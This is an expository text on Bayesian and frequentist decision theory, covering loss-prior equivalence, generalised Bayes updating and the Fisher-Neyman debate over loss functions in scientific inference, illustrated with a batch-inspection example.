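Suppose an inspector multiplies the loss by a positive weight w(θ), so that the same error matters more at some fault rates than at others. The best action after a sample x is then the one that minimises

∫ [w(θ) L(θ, a)] π(θ) f(x; θ) dθ = ∫ L(θ, a) [w(θ) π(θ)] f(x; θ) dθ.

On the right-hand side, the weight belongs to the prior. Rescaling w(θ)π(θ) so that it adds up to 1 only divides the expression by a constant, so the best action stays the same. An inspector who weights the loss and one who weights the prior therefore have the same Bayes rule. Spanos calls the loss and the prior "perfect substitutes" in this respect, and notes that a Bayesian can attach the weight to whichever makes the derivation easier.

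For the 3 faults in 25 items, with a uniform prior and plain squared error, the estimate is the mean of Beta(4, 23), 0.148. If the inspector divides the squared error by θ(1 − θ), as Hoff did in section two, this has the same effect as dividing the posterior density by θ(1 − θ), which gives Beta(3, 22), with a mean of 0.12. Haldane's prior from section three also gives 0.12 with plain squared error.

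A weight in the loss can also affect an estimate in the same way as strong prior beliefs. The inspector in section one who expected a fault rate of about 2% started from Beta(2, 98) and estimated 0.04. A second inspector, with a uniform prior, would also report 0.04 if the weight on the squared error were θ(1 − θ)⁹⁷. Under this weight, an error of a given size matters about a thousand times as much when the true rate is 1% as when it is 10%. Both inspectors would report (X + 2)/125 for any number of faults X. Yet after three faults, the first believes that the next item has a 4% chance of being faulty, while the second believes that the chance is 15%.

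A bet that pays $1 if the next item is faulty can tell the inspectors apart if a dollar is worth the same to them at every fault rate. The first would then pay up to 4 cents for it and the second up to 15 cents. But if the second inspector's weight applies to money too, that inspector would pay at most the weighted average of θ, which is also 4 cents.

### Rubin's weights

The statistician Herman Rubin derived this difficulty from axioms in a 1987 paper on the non-separability of utility from prior. According to Wechsler's *Rationality in Rubin's Sense* (1991), Rubin assumed as little as possible because he was looking for a consistent alternative to Bayesian behaviour. The axioms concern which actions a person would choose from each set of actions, including random mixtures of them. One requires the person to be able to choose from any set of up to three actions. Another concerns how the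 person chooses when some options are removed but the earlier choices are still available. A third, which Rubin called the "nature isn't against you" axiom, applies when chance decides which of several problems the person will face, and requires a separate decision for each.

With two technical axioms about infinite sets and continuity, these imply that a person who knows the state of nature maximises a utility function. For unknown states, Rubin added an axiom equivalent to Savage's *sure-thing principle*. Under this principle, someone who would prefer one act to another whether or not an event occurs should also prefer it before finding out. The person must then maximise a weighted sum of the utilities in the different states. This is what a Bayesian does, except that the weights need not be probabilities.

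The reason is that a utility function has no natural unit. Multiplying Uᵢ, the utility in state i, by a positive number aᵢ changes none of the choices someone would make knowing that state i holds. If the person gives state i a probability of pᵢ, the overall utility is

U = Σᵢ pᵢ aᵢ Uᵢ,

and only the product wᵢ = pᵢaᵢ affects choices.

Suppose a manufacturer believes that a batch is bad with probability 1/3, but a bad batch would leave it so short of cash that each dollar would be worth twice as much to it. Probability times the value of a dollar is 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 for a bad batch and 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 for a good one. The manufacturer is therefore indifferent between receiving a dollar if the batch is bad and receiving a dollar if it is good. An observer who assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both cases would infer that the manufacturer considers a bad batch as probable as a good one.

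Watching the manufacturer learn doesn't help the observer separate the loss from the prior, because the manufacturer's actual odds and the odds that the observer infers both change according to Bayes's theorem. If a test result is three times as probable for a bad batch as for a good one, the manufacturer's odds on a bad batch rise from 1:2 to 3:2, while the inferred odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1.

Rubin compared uncertainty about the state to a decision by a group. Each state is like a group member with its own utility scale, and adding the scales together requires a way to compare their units. Wechsler reports that Rubin thought this made little difference to the conclusion, since a consistent person still maximises a weighted sum. Anyone who wants separate probabilities and utilities can assume them.

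### What has a constant value?

Savage made such an assumption. His axioms require people to rank consequences in the same order in every state, so someone who prefers $100 to $50 when the batch is good must also prefer it when the batch is bad. The manufacturer who is short of cash meets this condition, because doubling every utility in one state does not change the ranking. To get a unique prior, Savage also had to assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. According to *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making*, the axioms do not imply this, and infinitely many priors are consistent with the same preferences.

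Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in *State-Dependent Utilities*, showed that someone who accepts Savage's assumption still has to decide which consequences it applies to. In their example, a dollar will be worth either 100 or 150 yen, and a trader is indifferent between receiving a dollar if the rate is 100 and receiving a dollar if it is 150. If dollars have a constant value, the trader considers the two rates equally probable. But the trader is also indifferent between 100 yen at the first rate and 150 yen at the second, so if yen have a constant value, the first rate must have a probability of 0.6. Both interpretations fit the trader's choices and assume constant utility, but dollars and yen can't both have a constant value if the exchange rate varies.

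A defender of Savage could describe the consequences more fully, so that a dollar to a nearly bankrupt firm and a dollar to a thriving one count as different consequences. Each might then have the same value in every state. However, Savage's construction also uses acts that produce the same consequence in every state, and some of these acts would be impossible. For example, a manufacturer can't be nearly bankrupt because of a bad batch if the batch is good.

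Schervish and colleagues propose asking about hypothetical lotteries that determine both the prize and the state at known odds. Suppose a lottery makes the batch equally likely to be good or bad. An interviewer could ask how many extra dollars if the batch is good the manufacturer would trade for one extra dollar if it is bad. The manufacturer would answer two, because an extra dollar is worth twice as much to it when the batch is bad. The interviewer could then recover the probability of 1/3. But nobody can run a lottery that makes a batch good or bad after the fact, so the interviewer has to rely on what the manufacturer says it would choose.

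### A belief or a weighting of risks?

People can have beliefs that their choices don't reveal. The inspector with the uniform prior can say that the next item has a 15% chance of being faulty. But the word "prior" can mean either such a belief or a set of weights that also reflects losses.

A prior that expresses a belief implies predictions, and data can conflict with them. The three faults arguably do so for an inspector who believes Beta(2, 98). The inspector with the uniform prior and the weighted loss can use Beta(2, 98) in the same calculation, but gave three or more faults a probability of 88% and so has no reason to be surprised by them.

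The priors we derive from admissible rules using the complete class theorem only weight risks, so they change whenever the losses change. In the one-item inspection in section three, one mistake had twice the loss of the other, and the natural rule was a Bayes rule if the lower fault rate had a prior probability between 0.217 and 0.714. If both mistakes have the same loss, the range is 0.357 to 0.833, even though the inspector behaves the same way. We therefore can't infer the inspector's beliefs from either range without a further assumption about the losses.

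Wechsler finds a similar contrast between Rubin and Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the subjective theory of probability. De Finetti took a prior to be a person's actual degree of belief, which that person must know. Rubin supposed that a consistent person has a true overall utility function but may not know it, and might need an infinitely fast computer to find it. This made Rubin more concerned than de Finetti with what happens when the declared prior is wrong.

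A manufacturer that only has to choose an action can use weights of either kind. But if it passes a posterior to a customer with different losses, the prior has to be a belief. Otherwise the posterior already contains the manufacturer's losses, and the customer would be adding its own losses to them.

### Updating with a loss in place of a likelihood

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, put a loss function into the update deliberately. They object that Bayes's theorem requires a complete model of the data even when the analyst cares about only one feature, such as the median. In their approach, known as *generalised Bayes*, the parameter is the value of θ that minimises the average of a loss ℓ(θ, x) over the unknown distribution of the data. This loss measures how badly θ fits an observation x, whereas L(θ, a) measures the cost of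 an action. If ℓ(θ, x) is |θ − x|, for example, the parameter is the median. The update is

π(θ | x) ∝ π(θ) exp{−η ℓ(θ, x)},

where η is a positive number called the *learning rate*. If ℓ(θ, x) is −log f(x; θ) and η is 1, the exponential is the likelihood and the formula is Bayes's theorem.

To apply this to the batch, record each faulty item as 1 and each sound item as 0, and use the squared error (θ − x)², whose average is smallest when θ is the fault rate. After 3 faults in 25 items, the losses add up to

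3(1 − θ)² + 22θ² = 25(θ − 0.12)² + 2.64.

With a uniform prior, the generalised posterior is a normal curve centred on 0.12 with a variance of 1/(50η), cut off at 0 and 1. The middle 95% of the probability runs from 0.010 to 0.410 if η is 1, and from 0.017 to 0.248 if η is 4.73. The ordinary posterior's middle 95% ran from 0.044 to 0.302. As η approaches zero, the generalised posterior approaches the prior, and as η grows, the probability concentrates around 0.12.

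The squared error doesn't determine η, because its size depends on the units. Measuring fault rates in percentage points would multiply every loss by 10,000. Bissiri and colleagues suggest several ways to choose η, one of which is to make the expected loss from a single observation equal to an expected loss based on the prior. For squared error with a normal prior, this gives η = 1/(2σ²), where σ² is the variance of an observation. Estimating σ² as 0.12 × 0.88 gives η = 4.73. For a uniform prior the method gives η = 0, and Bissiri and colleagues advise against using it there. They also suggest matching the posterior to frequentist confidence intervals, which supports a figure similar to 4.73. With η = 4.73, the normal curve has a variance of 0.0042 before the cut-off, the same as the estimated sampling variance of the observed proportion. An analyst who chooses η this way uses the sampling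 distribution to decide how much a Bayesian should learn from the data.

The choice of learning rate, η, can matter a great deal. In one example, Bissiri and colleagues group southern US states by their votes in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. Two versions of their calibration gave learning rates of 0.0036 and 0.0012. They describe the result as quite stable and use the smaller value. But tripling η cubes the data's relative support for one grouping over another, so 10 to 1 becomes 1,000 to 1.

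### The coherence argument

Bissiri and colleagues justify the exponential by treating the reported distribution as an action. Its loss is the average of ηℓ(θ, x) under that distribution, plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. They require that updating on two observations in turn give the same result as updating on both together. Within a broad family of penalties, only the Kullback–Leibler divergence meets this requirement, and minimising the combined loss then gives their formula. The formula meets the requirement because multiplying exp{−ηℓ(θ, x₁)} by exp{−ηℓ(θ, x₂)} gives exp{−η[ℓ(θ, x₁) + ℓ(θ, x₂)]}.

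Every positive learning rate passes this test, so coherence cannot determine η. The argument also depends on assuming that the posterior should depend only on the prior and the loss, and that losses from separate observations add up. *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* (2022) considers losses that depend on the prior and so change as each observation updates it. The paper replaces simple addition with a condition that refers to an updating rule chosen in advance, and concedes that this gives the discussion "a circular feeling".

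The penalty also gives the generalised posterior its spread. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, point out that someone who ranked distributions only by their average loss could always do best by putting all the probability on a single value. For the batch, that value is 0.12. The width of the curve around 0.12 therefore reflects the penalty for moving away from the uniform prior, and η sets the strength of that penalty.

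### Belief posteriors and decision posteriors

Bissiri and colleagues call their formula a valid update of beliefs. McAlinn and Takanashi accept this only for some losses. They define a *belief posterior* as the result of conditioning a joint probability model for θ and the data on what was observed. A *decision posterior* is a distribution over actions that someone chooses after seeing the data because it does best by a stated criterion. It is a randomised decision rule, and its "prior" is only a starting default.

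They show that generalised Bayes produces a belief posterior if and only if

ℓ(θ, x) = −(1/η) log p(x; θ) + c(x)

for some family of probability distributions p(x; θ) and some term c(x) that does not involve θ. The term c(x) has no effect on the posterior, because it multiplies the density by the same factor at every θ.

The squared error for the batch fails this test. To pass, the probabilities of a sound and a faulty item would have to be fixed multiples of exp{−ηθ²} and exp{−η(1 − θ)²} respectively, and add up to 1 at every fault rate θ. If η is 1, the multiples that give a total of 1 at θ = 0 and θ = 1 give 1.14 at θ = 0.5. A more direct objection to treating the result as a belief is that anyone who has a uniform prior and accepts that the items are independent is already committed to Beta(4, 23), and can't also believe the cut-off normal curve. Generalised Bayes is more attractive when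 the analyst has no model for the data and so no competing posterior.

McAlinn and Takanashi's own example concerns the standard deviation σ of n measurements yᵢ with a mean of zero. The analyst uses the loss Σyᵢ²/(2σ²). Under a normal model, the negative log-likelihood is, apart from a constant,

n log σ + Σyᵢ²/(2σ²).

The loss omits n log σ, which depends on σ and so can't be part of c(x). Suppose there are ten measurements whose squares add up to 40, and η is 1. The normal likelihood is highest at σ = 2 and favours it over σ = 10 by about 80,000 to 1. The exponentiated loss is exp(−5), or 0.0067, at σ = 2 and exp(−0.2), or 0.82, at σ = 10, so it favours σ = 10 by about 120 to 1. No other likelihood would justify this update, because the exponentiated loss increases with σ for every set of measurements that aren't all zero, whereas the total probability of all possible measurements must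 be 1 for every σ.

The example is extreme, because this loss is always lowest when σ is infinite, and few analysts would choose such a loss. Multiplying the prior by σ⁻¹⁰ would restore the normal model's answer, but an eleventh measurement would require a different prior.

Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the posterior expresses the analyst's beliefs either. For continuous data, the absolute error |θ − x| passes because exp{−η|θ − x|} is proportional to the density of a Laplace distribution centred on θ. An analyst who chose this loss to estimate a median without a model would get the same posterior as someone who believed that the data followed a Laplace distribution, though the analyst may not believe that.

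The decision reading doesn't fit how people use a generalised posterior. They use it to describe their uncertainty, and hardly anyone picks an estimate from it at random. McAlinn and Takanashi say that a generalised posterior does not describe uncertainty unless the loss comes from a likelihood.

### Why Bayes factors lose their meaning

In generalised Bayes, the average that a Bayes factor would compare between two models is

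Z = ∫ π(θ) exp{−η ℓ(θ, x)} dθ.

In the example with the ten measurements, subtracting 5 from the loss leaves the posterior for σ unchanged but multiplies Z by exp(5), or about 148. The ratio of this Z to a rival model's Z therefore changes by the same factor. The loss can't be shifted this way when it comes from a probability model, because the probabilities of all possible samples have to add up to 1.

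Such differences arise in practice with *empirical likelihood*, a method that gives each observation a weight instead of assuming a particular distribution. McAlinn and Takanashi note that, for n observations, two standard ways of writing its loss differ by n log n. With 25 observations and a learning rate of 1, switching between them changes Z by a factor of 25²⁵, or about 10³⁵.

Subtracting each model's lowest possible loss would remove the ambiguity, but also the information about which model's best fit is better. McAlinn and Takanashi instead recommend using a proper score to compare how well the models predict new observations. A term that doesn't involve θ doesn't affect these predictions.

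Their objection does not apply to every comparison. Bissiri and colleagues calculate what they call a general Bayes factor for each of 15,608 genetic markers in 918 colon cancer patients, to find markers associated with survival. They take the loss from a *partial likelihood*, which uses the order of the deaths and avoids modelling how the risk of death changes over time. For each marker, they compare no effect with a range of possible effects under the same loss. A term that doesn't involve the effect then multiplies both sides equally and cancels.

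The learning rate η does not cancel. Bissiri and colleagues set it to 1 in the cancer study, as in ordinary Bayesian updating, but there is no such default for a loss that doesn't come from a likelihood. With the squared-error loss for the batch, the data support a fault rate of 0.12 over 0.30 by 2.2 to 1 if η is 1 and by 46 to 1 if η is 4.73. With the binomial likelihood, the ratio is 9.8 to 1.

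## Does scientific inference need a loss function?

A manufacturer can state in dollars what it loses by shipping a bad batch, but a geneticist who wants to know whether two genes lie on the same chromosome usually has no such figure for a wrong answer. Fisher and several later statisticians concluded that Wald's theory suits manufacturing but not scientific research. Neyman replied that research also ends in a choice of what to do next, and that the rules for making this choice should take its consequences into account.

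### The factory and the laboratory

In *acceptance sampling*, an inspector accepts or rejects a batch after examining a sample. The US standards agency NIST gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested would have risked malfunctions in battle. According to a statistics textbook from Macmillan, Fisher agreed that acceptance sampling is a decision problem but insisted that scientific inference is completely different.

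In *Statistical Methods and Scientific Induction*, Fisher (1955) complained that phrases such as "inductive behavior" had misled mathematicians who had no personal contact with the natural sciences into treating significance tests as a kind of acceptance procedure. In a later edition of *The Design of Experiments*, he objected that any estimate of the loss from a wrong conclusion in pure research is a pretence, and that it would also be "inadmissible and irrelevant in judging the state of the scientific evidence".

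The second reason is stronger. If a drug damages the liver, its maker may lose billions, but the size of that loss has no bearing on whether the drug damages the liver.

George Tiao and George Box supported the first reason in 1975, in a passage that Spanos quotes. They accepted that a business may know its losses approximately, but said that scientists often can't know in advance how people will use their results. Spanos adds an example from the statistician S. K. Chatterjee, in which a scientist at a pharmaceutical company studies a new drug. The scientist will use the findings to choose a line of research, while the company will use them to make business decisions and the government will use them to set policy on health care and drug control. Their losses differ, but the evidence about the drug is the same for all three. If the scientist reported only the best action for the company, the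 government could not recover the evidence from it.

David Cox thought that even in problems that clearly involve a decision, the main difficulty might lie in specifying the losses and other inputs rather than combining them, and that statisticians contribute mostly by presenting the evidence clearly for discussion. Donald Rubin takes a similar view in *Conditional calibration and the sage statistician*. He finds decision theory appealing, but says that the considerations behind real decisions are too fuzzy and changeable for its full formal structure to be useful.

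Spanos also argues that minimising losses can lead a factory away from the truth. In his example, a maker of nuts and bolts knows that its buyer checks only the first and last boxes of an order. To minimise its losses from returned goods, the maker estimates the quality of the order from those two boxes alone, which is a terrible way to estimate the true fault rate. But the maker is predicting what the buyer will find, which is a different problem from estimating the fault rate. The example is a good reason to check that a loss function fits the question, but it doesn't show that a loss for errors about θ would mislead anyone.

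### "Decide that" and "decide to"

The statistician John Tukey worried that decision theory might take over all of statistics. In a 1955 dinner talk, published in 1960 and summarised in *Tukey on Decisions and Conclusions* (Lakens, 2022), he proposed a "conclusion theory" to stand beside it. For Tukey, to make a decision is to act for the present as if something were true. A conclusion is a statement that scientists add to the body of established knowledge and keep until they meet unusually strong evidence against it. They reach it by weighing the evidence carefully, but "without regard to consequences of specific actions in specific circumstances".

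Suppose a farmer has to choose between two varieties of wheat that cost the same. In a trial, the first variety did better by half a standard error. The farmer should plant it, since there is no reason to prefer the other. But a difference at least this large in its favour would occur in 31% of trials if the two were equally good, so an agronomist would not conclude that the first variety is better.

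Esarey (2013), in *Scientific Conclusions versus Scientific Decisions, or We're Having Tukey for Thanksgiving*, finds these categories clear as descriptions but not clear enough for a researcher to use in choosing a method. One difficulty is that the agronomist still has to choose how strong the evidence must be. A false conclusion also does harm, because other researchers will build on it. Tukey excludes the consequences of specific actions, but it is hard to see how anyone could set a standard for conclusions without considering these more general consequences.

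The philosopher Ian Hacking made a related distinction in 1965: "Deciding that something is the case differs from deciding to do something." In his view, only the second belongs to decision theory. One could reply that announcing a result is also an action, as Cox had granted in 1958, if the word "decision" is not taken too narrowly. But Cox added that decision theory starts from a given list of possible actions, whereas a main problem of inference is to work out which statements are useful and what they mean.

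Birnbaum applies the distinction to the tests of Neyman and Pearson. In his example, a good batch of lamps has 4% faulty and a bad one 10%, and the manufacturer ships the batch if fewer than three lamps in a sample of 25 are faulty. This rule ships 92% of good batches and 54% of bad ones. On a *behavioural* reading, the result of passing the test is that the manufacturer ships the batch, which may be sensible if, for instance, bad batches are rare. On an *evidential* reading, the result is a statement about how far the sample supports one fault rate over the other. Here the support is slight, because good batches pass less than twice as often as bad ones.

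Birnbaum therefore wants scientists to report a rejection together with both error probabilities. He considers it strong evidence if the probabilities of type I and type II errors are 0.06 and 0.08, and very strong if they are 0.01 and 0.2. He calls a rejection worthless if both are 0.5, since tossing a coin would do as well. These judgements match the ratio of the probabilities of rejecting under the two hypotheses, which is about 15 in the first case, 80 in the second and 1 in the third. Even strong evidence is not enough for a scientific conclusion, because the geneticist must also judge whether the statistical model is adequate and whether the conclusion fits with what is already known.

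Birnbaum also argues that such statements don't behave like the actions in decision theory. One difficulty arises in Cox's example of the two instruments in section four, where error probabilities averaged over both would misstate the strength of the evidence from the one actually used. A decision theorist can deal with this by making the stated confidence part of the action, as with the scale readings in the same section. Birnbaum offers no precise theory of evidence and doubts that anyone can give one.

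### Neyman's inductive behaviour

Neyman (1957), in *"Inductive Behavior" as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, divides the last stage of research into three steps. The scientist uses imagination to think of hypotheses that might explain the data, deduces what each would imply, and then decides how to act, which may only mean adopting an attitude to the hypotheses. Neyman calls the third step an act of will and denies that it is reasoning.

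One of Neyman's examples is Fisher's analysis of some experiments with mice. Fisher tested whether four kinds of cross produced the same proportions of coat types, found a p-value below 0.01, and wrote that the departures from equal proportions "are not fortuitous". But if the proportions were equal, a p-value this small would still occur about 1% of the time, so the statement does not follow from the p-value. According to Neyman, Fisher was taking a calculated risk. Presumably Fisher would have designed his next experiments as if the proportions differed.

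Neyman also objected that Fisher applied the same cutoff automatically. Neyman suggested a significance level of perhaps 0.001 when wrongly rejecting a hypothesis would have grave consequences. In another problem, the probability of detecting an important departure from the hypothesis might be well below 0.5 at the 0.01 level but 0.8 at the 0.05 level, and the looser level might then be better.

Neyman's criticism of another of Fisher's analyses doesn't require costs in dollars. Fisher had data on eye colour in 33 families of *Gammarus*, a small crustacean. He found no significant differences between the families and concluded that they effectively all agreed. Neyman wanted to know how large a difference would matter, and how often the test would miss one that large. If the test would often miss such a difference, the experiment was too small to support a definite attitude either way. A scientist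 has to answer both questions to interpret the result, and the first requires a judgement about importance that the data don't supply.

Neyman's best-known illustration is less persuasive. Before flying on a pleasure trip, he was firmly convinced that the plane would not crash, but he bought insurance anyway because of the consequences if it did. The example shows that beliefs alone do not determine actions, which Fisher could accept. It also suggests that people can judge the probability of a crash without first considering the price of insurance.

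His examples from astronomy come closer to showing that research itself involves losses. Neyman and his colleagues were studying how galaxies are distributed in space, and their first model fitted the photographs poorly. They decided to try modelling the observational errors more realistically, which required a new programme of observations. A wrong choice would have wasted years of work, and they had to choose without knowing whether the universe was expanding.

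Fisher blamed Neyman for the behavioural approach, but Pearson (1955) replied in *Statistical Concepts in Their Relation to Reality* that the "original heresy" had been his own. Mayo (1992) nevertheless argues that Pearson valued tests for distinguishing genuine effects from spurious ones, and rejected the view that they are routines for accepting and rejecting hypotheses. Birnbaum concludes that the same mathematics supports two Neyman–Pearson theories, one about behaviour and one about evidence. He thinks researchers mostly use the second, although nobody has worked it out systematically.

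Neyman did not want one loss function for everybody either. He proposed that statisticians study all possible rules, so that each person could choose the one that best suited their preferences and beliefs. That would help Chatterjee's company and government, but it does not determine which rule the scientist should use before publishing.

### How sure must a scientist be?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953) that scientists cannot leave the losses to other people. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that the strength of evidence needed depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that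 a batch of belt buckles is sound.

If wrongly accepting a hypothesis is c times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accepting has the lower expected loss when the probability of the hypothesis is above c/(1 + c). If c is 1 for the buckles, a probability just above 0.5 is enough. If c is 999 for the drug, the probability must be above 0.999.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decisions to others. A scientific hypothesis bears on many choices, and the loss from accepting it by mistake differs from one choice to another. If a scientist reports that a batch of lamps is sound with probability 0.98, a shop can buy it for garden lighting while a hospital refuses it for an operating theatre. Jeffrey's view is close to the Bayesian reply in section six that the posterior is the whole answer.

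Rudner had anticipated this move. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.98 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.98. Jeffrey rightly replied that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a statement about it, but there is a better version of Rudner's point. Before calculating a posterior, the inspector has to accept a statistical model and a record of the data. Suppose one of the 25 items has a slight defect that may or may not count as a fault. With a uniform prior, counting it as a fourth fault raises the probability that the fault rate is above 0.1 from 0.74 to 0.89. The inspector could report both figures, but nobody can do this for every doubtful item and assumption in a large study. At some point the inspector has to settle on a model and a record that seem safe enough.

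Isaac Levi took a third position in the 1960s. He agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but thought that the losses could come from science's own aims of avoiding error and finding informative answers. In *Gambling with Truth*, he combined the two aims in a rule. If there are n possible, equally informative answers, the scientist rejects those with a probability below q/n, where q is a number between 0 and 1 that measures the scientist's boldness.

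In section one, the observer ended with a probability of 0.79 that the tea taster had some skill and 0.21 that she was guessing. With two possible answers, the cutoff is q/2. A bold observer with q = 1 rejects guessing and concludes that the taster has skill, while an observer with q below 0.42 suspends judgement.

Levi's rule minimises the probability of excluding the truth plus q times the share of the possible answers that remain. This has the same form as Rougier's loss for intervals in section two, which adds the interval's length to a penalty κ for missing θ, with κ equal to 1/q. For the batch with 3 faults in 25, dividing the range of fault rates into ever smaller equal steps gives an interval from 0.033 to 0.278 if q is 1, and from 0.013 to 0.376 if q is 0.1. The interval doesn't depend on the cost of refunds, but it does depend on q, which represents how bold the scientist is and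 can't be determined from the data. Rudner could add that someone testing drugs ought to be less bold than someone testing buckles.

### The losses behind a 5% level

A scientist who tests at the conventional 5% level doesn't state any losses, but the test is the best rule only for some losses. Suppose that Birnbaum's manufacturer receives good and bad batches equally often. Three faults in 25 lamps are 3.8 times as probable from a bad batch as from a good one, and four faults are 10 times as probable. The manufacturer minimises its expected loss by withholding the batch whenever this ratio exceeds the cost of withholding a good batch divided by the cost of shipping a bad one. If it tests at the 5% level, it withholds the batch after four or more faults, which is best only if withholding a good batch costs between 3.8 and 10 times as much as shipping a bad one.

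The implied losses change if the manufacturer tests more lamps at the same level:

| Lamps tested | Faults needed to withhold | Good batches withheld | Bad batches shipped | Cost of withholding a good batch, as a multiple of shipping a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4 | 1.7% | 76% | 3.8 to 10 |
| 250 | 16 | 4.5% | 2% | 0.24 to 0.64 |

With 250 lamps, the 5% test makes sense only if shipping a bad batch is the worse mistake. But testing more lamps doesn't change which mistake costs a manufacturer more. The range also depends on how common bad batches are. If only one batch in ten is bad, the range for 25 lamps falls to between 0.42 and 1.1. A significance level therefore implies a combination of losses and prior probabilities, which, as section seven explained, an observer can't separate by watching what someone does.

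The economist Deirdre McCloskey complains that Fisher's rule of two standard deviations ignores "the size of the prize and the expected cost of going for it". Fisher's cutoff is easier to defend in the setting he had in mind. *On the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing* (2023) quotes Robinson and Wainer, who say that Fisher thought such tests made sense only within a continuing series of experiments. A false alarm then does little harm, because the next experiment will probably expose it, whereas a researcher who misses a real effect may abandon it. This is a good argument for a lenient significance level, but it relies on weighing the losses from each error, and it fails if nobody repeats the experiment.

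In 2017, Benjamin and colleagues proposed lowering the significance level for new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) reports their finding that, in psychology and experimental economics, results with p-values below 0.005 were about twice as likely to replicate as those between 0.005 and 0.05. Machete objects that they did not work out how many real effects the stricter level would miss.

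Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 describe real effects, and their studies detect a real effect 80% of the time at the 5% level. They will announce 80 real effects and 45 false ones, so 36% of their announcements will be wrong. At the 0.005 level, studies of the same size detect about half of the real effects. The researchers then announce 50 real effects and four or five false ones, so 8% of their announcements are wrong. The stricter level avoids about 40 false announcements but misses 30 more real effects. It is worthwhile if a false announcement does more than about three quarters as much harm as a missed effect.

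If half of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the stricter level would lose 150 discoveries to avoid about 22 false announcements. It would then be worth using only if a false announcement were nearly seven times as bad as a missed discovery. Machete points out that in practice nobody can calculate the share of hypotheses that are true. This is a serious difficulty in deriving a level from losses, but keeping the level at 5% doesn't remove it.

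In medicine, more is known about the harm that each kind of error causes. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) calculated the best significance level for drug trials by comparing the harm from approving an ineffective drug with the harm from rejecting an effective one. They estimated both from data on the burden of each disease. The best level was roughly 25% for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, and somewhat below the usual 2.5% for prostate cancer. These figures depend on the prior probability that a drug works and on treating the whole burden of a disease as a measure of what patients would gain or lose. But critics can examine and dispute these assumptions, which they can't do with a level that everyone uses out of habit.

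### One report for many readers

Chatterjee's scientist still has to write a report for people whose losses differ. Isaiah Andrews and Jesse Shapiro studied this problem in "A Model of Scientific Communication" (2021). In the usual decision theory, the statistician's report is the action and directly determines the loss. In Andrews and Shapiro's model, readers combine the report with their own beliefs and then choose their own actions. The best report helps readers choose well and need not be the best estimate.

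Suppose a trial measures the effect of a treatment that everyone knows can't do harm. The estimate is normally distributed around the true effect with a standard error of 1, so it can still be negative by chance. Replacing negative estimates with zero always reduces the expected squared error. If the true effect is zero, it halves it, from 1 to 0.5, but a reader who averages the results of many such trials would then get about 0.4 instead of zero. The original estimates would average to about the true effect, and any reader who wants to replace a negative estimate with zero can do so.

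This supports Fisher and Tukey on an important point, because a loss function for the estimate can lead a scientist to discard information that readers need. But the argument also uses the readers' own loss functions, and it assumes that readers know how the scientist produced the report and can use the report well. A full report is less helpful to a doctor who has five minutes to read it and may need a recommendation.

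In "Certified Decisions" (2025), Andrews and Jiafeng Chen attach to each recommended action a *certificate*, an upper bound on its loss that holds with a probability of at least, say, 95% over repeated samples. They prove that certificates constructed from confidence sets can be as good as any others. An action's certificate is then its largest loss at any parameter value in the set, and the recommended action is the one for which this is smallest.

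Suppose the manufacturer in section two tests 50 items and finds no faults. A one-sided 95% confidence interval for the fault rate runs from zero to 0.058. If the rate is in this range, shipping the batch would cost at most about $5,800 in refunds, while scrapping it would cost $10,000. The recommendation is to ship, with a certificate of $5,800. A buyer with different losses can use the same interval to find a different action and bound. Whenever the interval contains the true rate, every reader's bound holds. A confidence interval can therefore serve readers whose losses the scientist doesn't know, even if they have different priors.

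The guarantee applies to the procedure as a whole and need not hold for just the cases when the manufacturer ships. If every batch had a fault rate of 0.12, the manufacturer would rarely ship one, but the refunds would exceed the certificate every time it did. The certificate also does not limit the loss in the remaining 5% of samples. For losses with no upper limit, Andrews and Chen offer a version that uses the e-values from section four.

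Such caution can be expensive. After 25 items with no faults, the interval still extends to 0.113, so refunds could reach $11,300 and a manufacturer using this method would scrap the batch. It would ship only after 29 items with no faults. Under a uniform prior, expected refunds fall below $10,000 after only nine faultless items.
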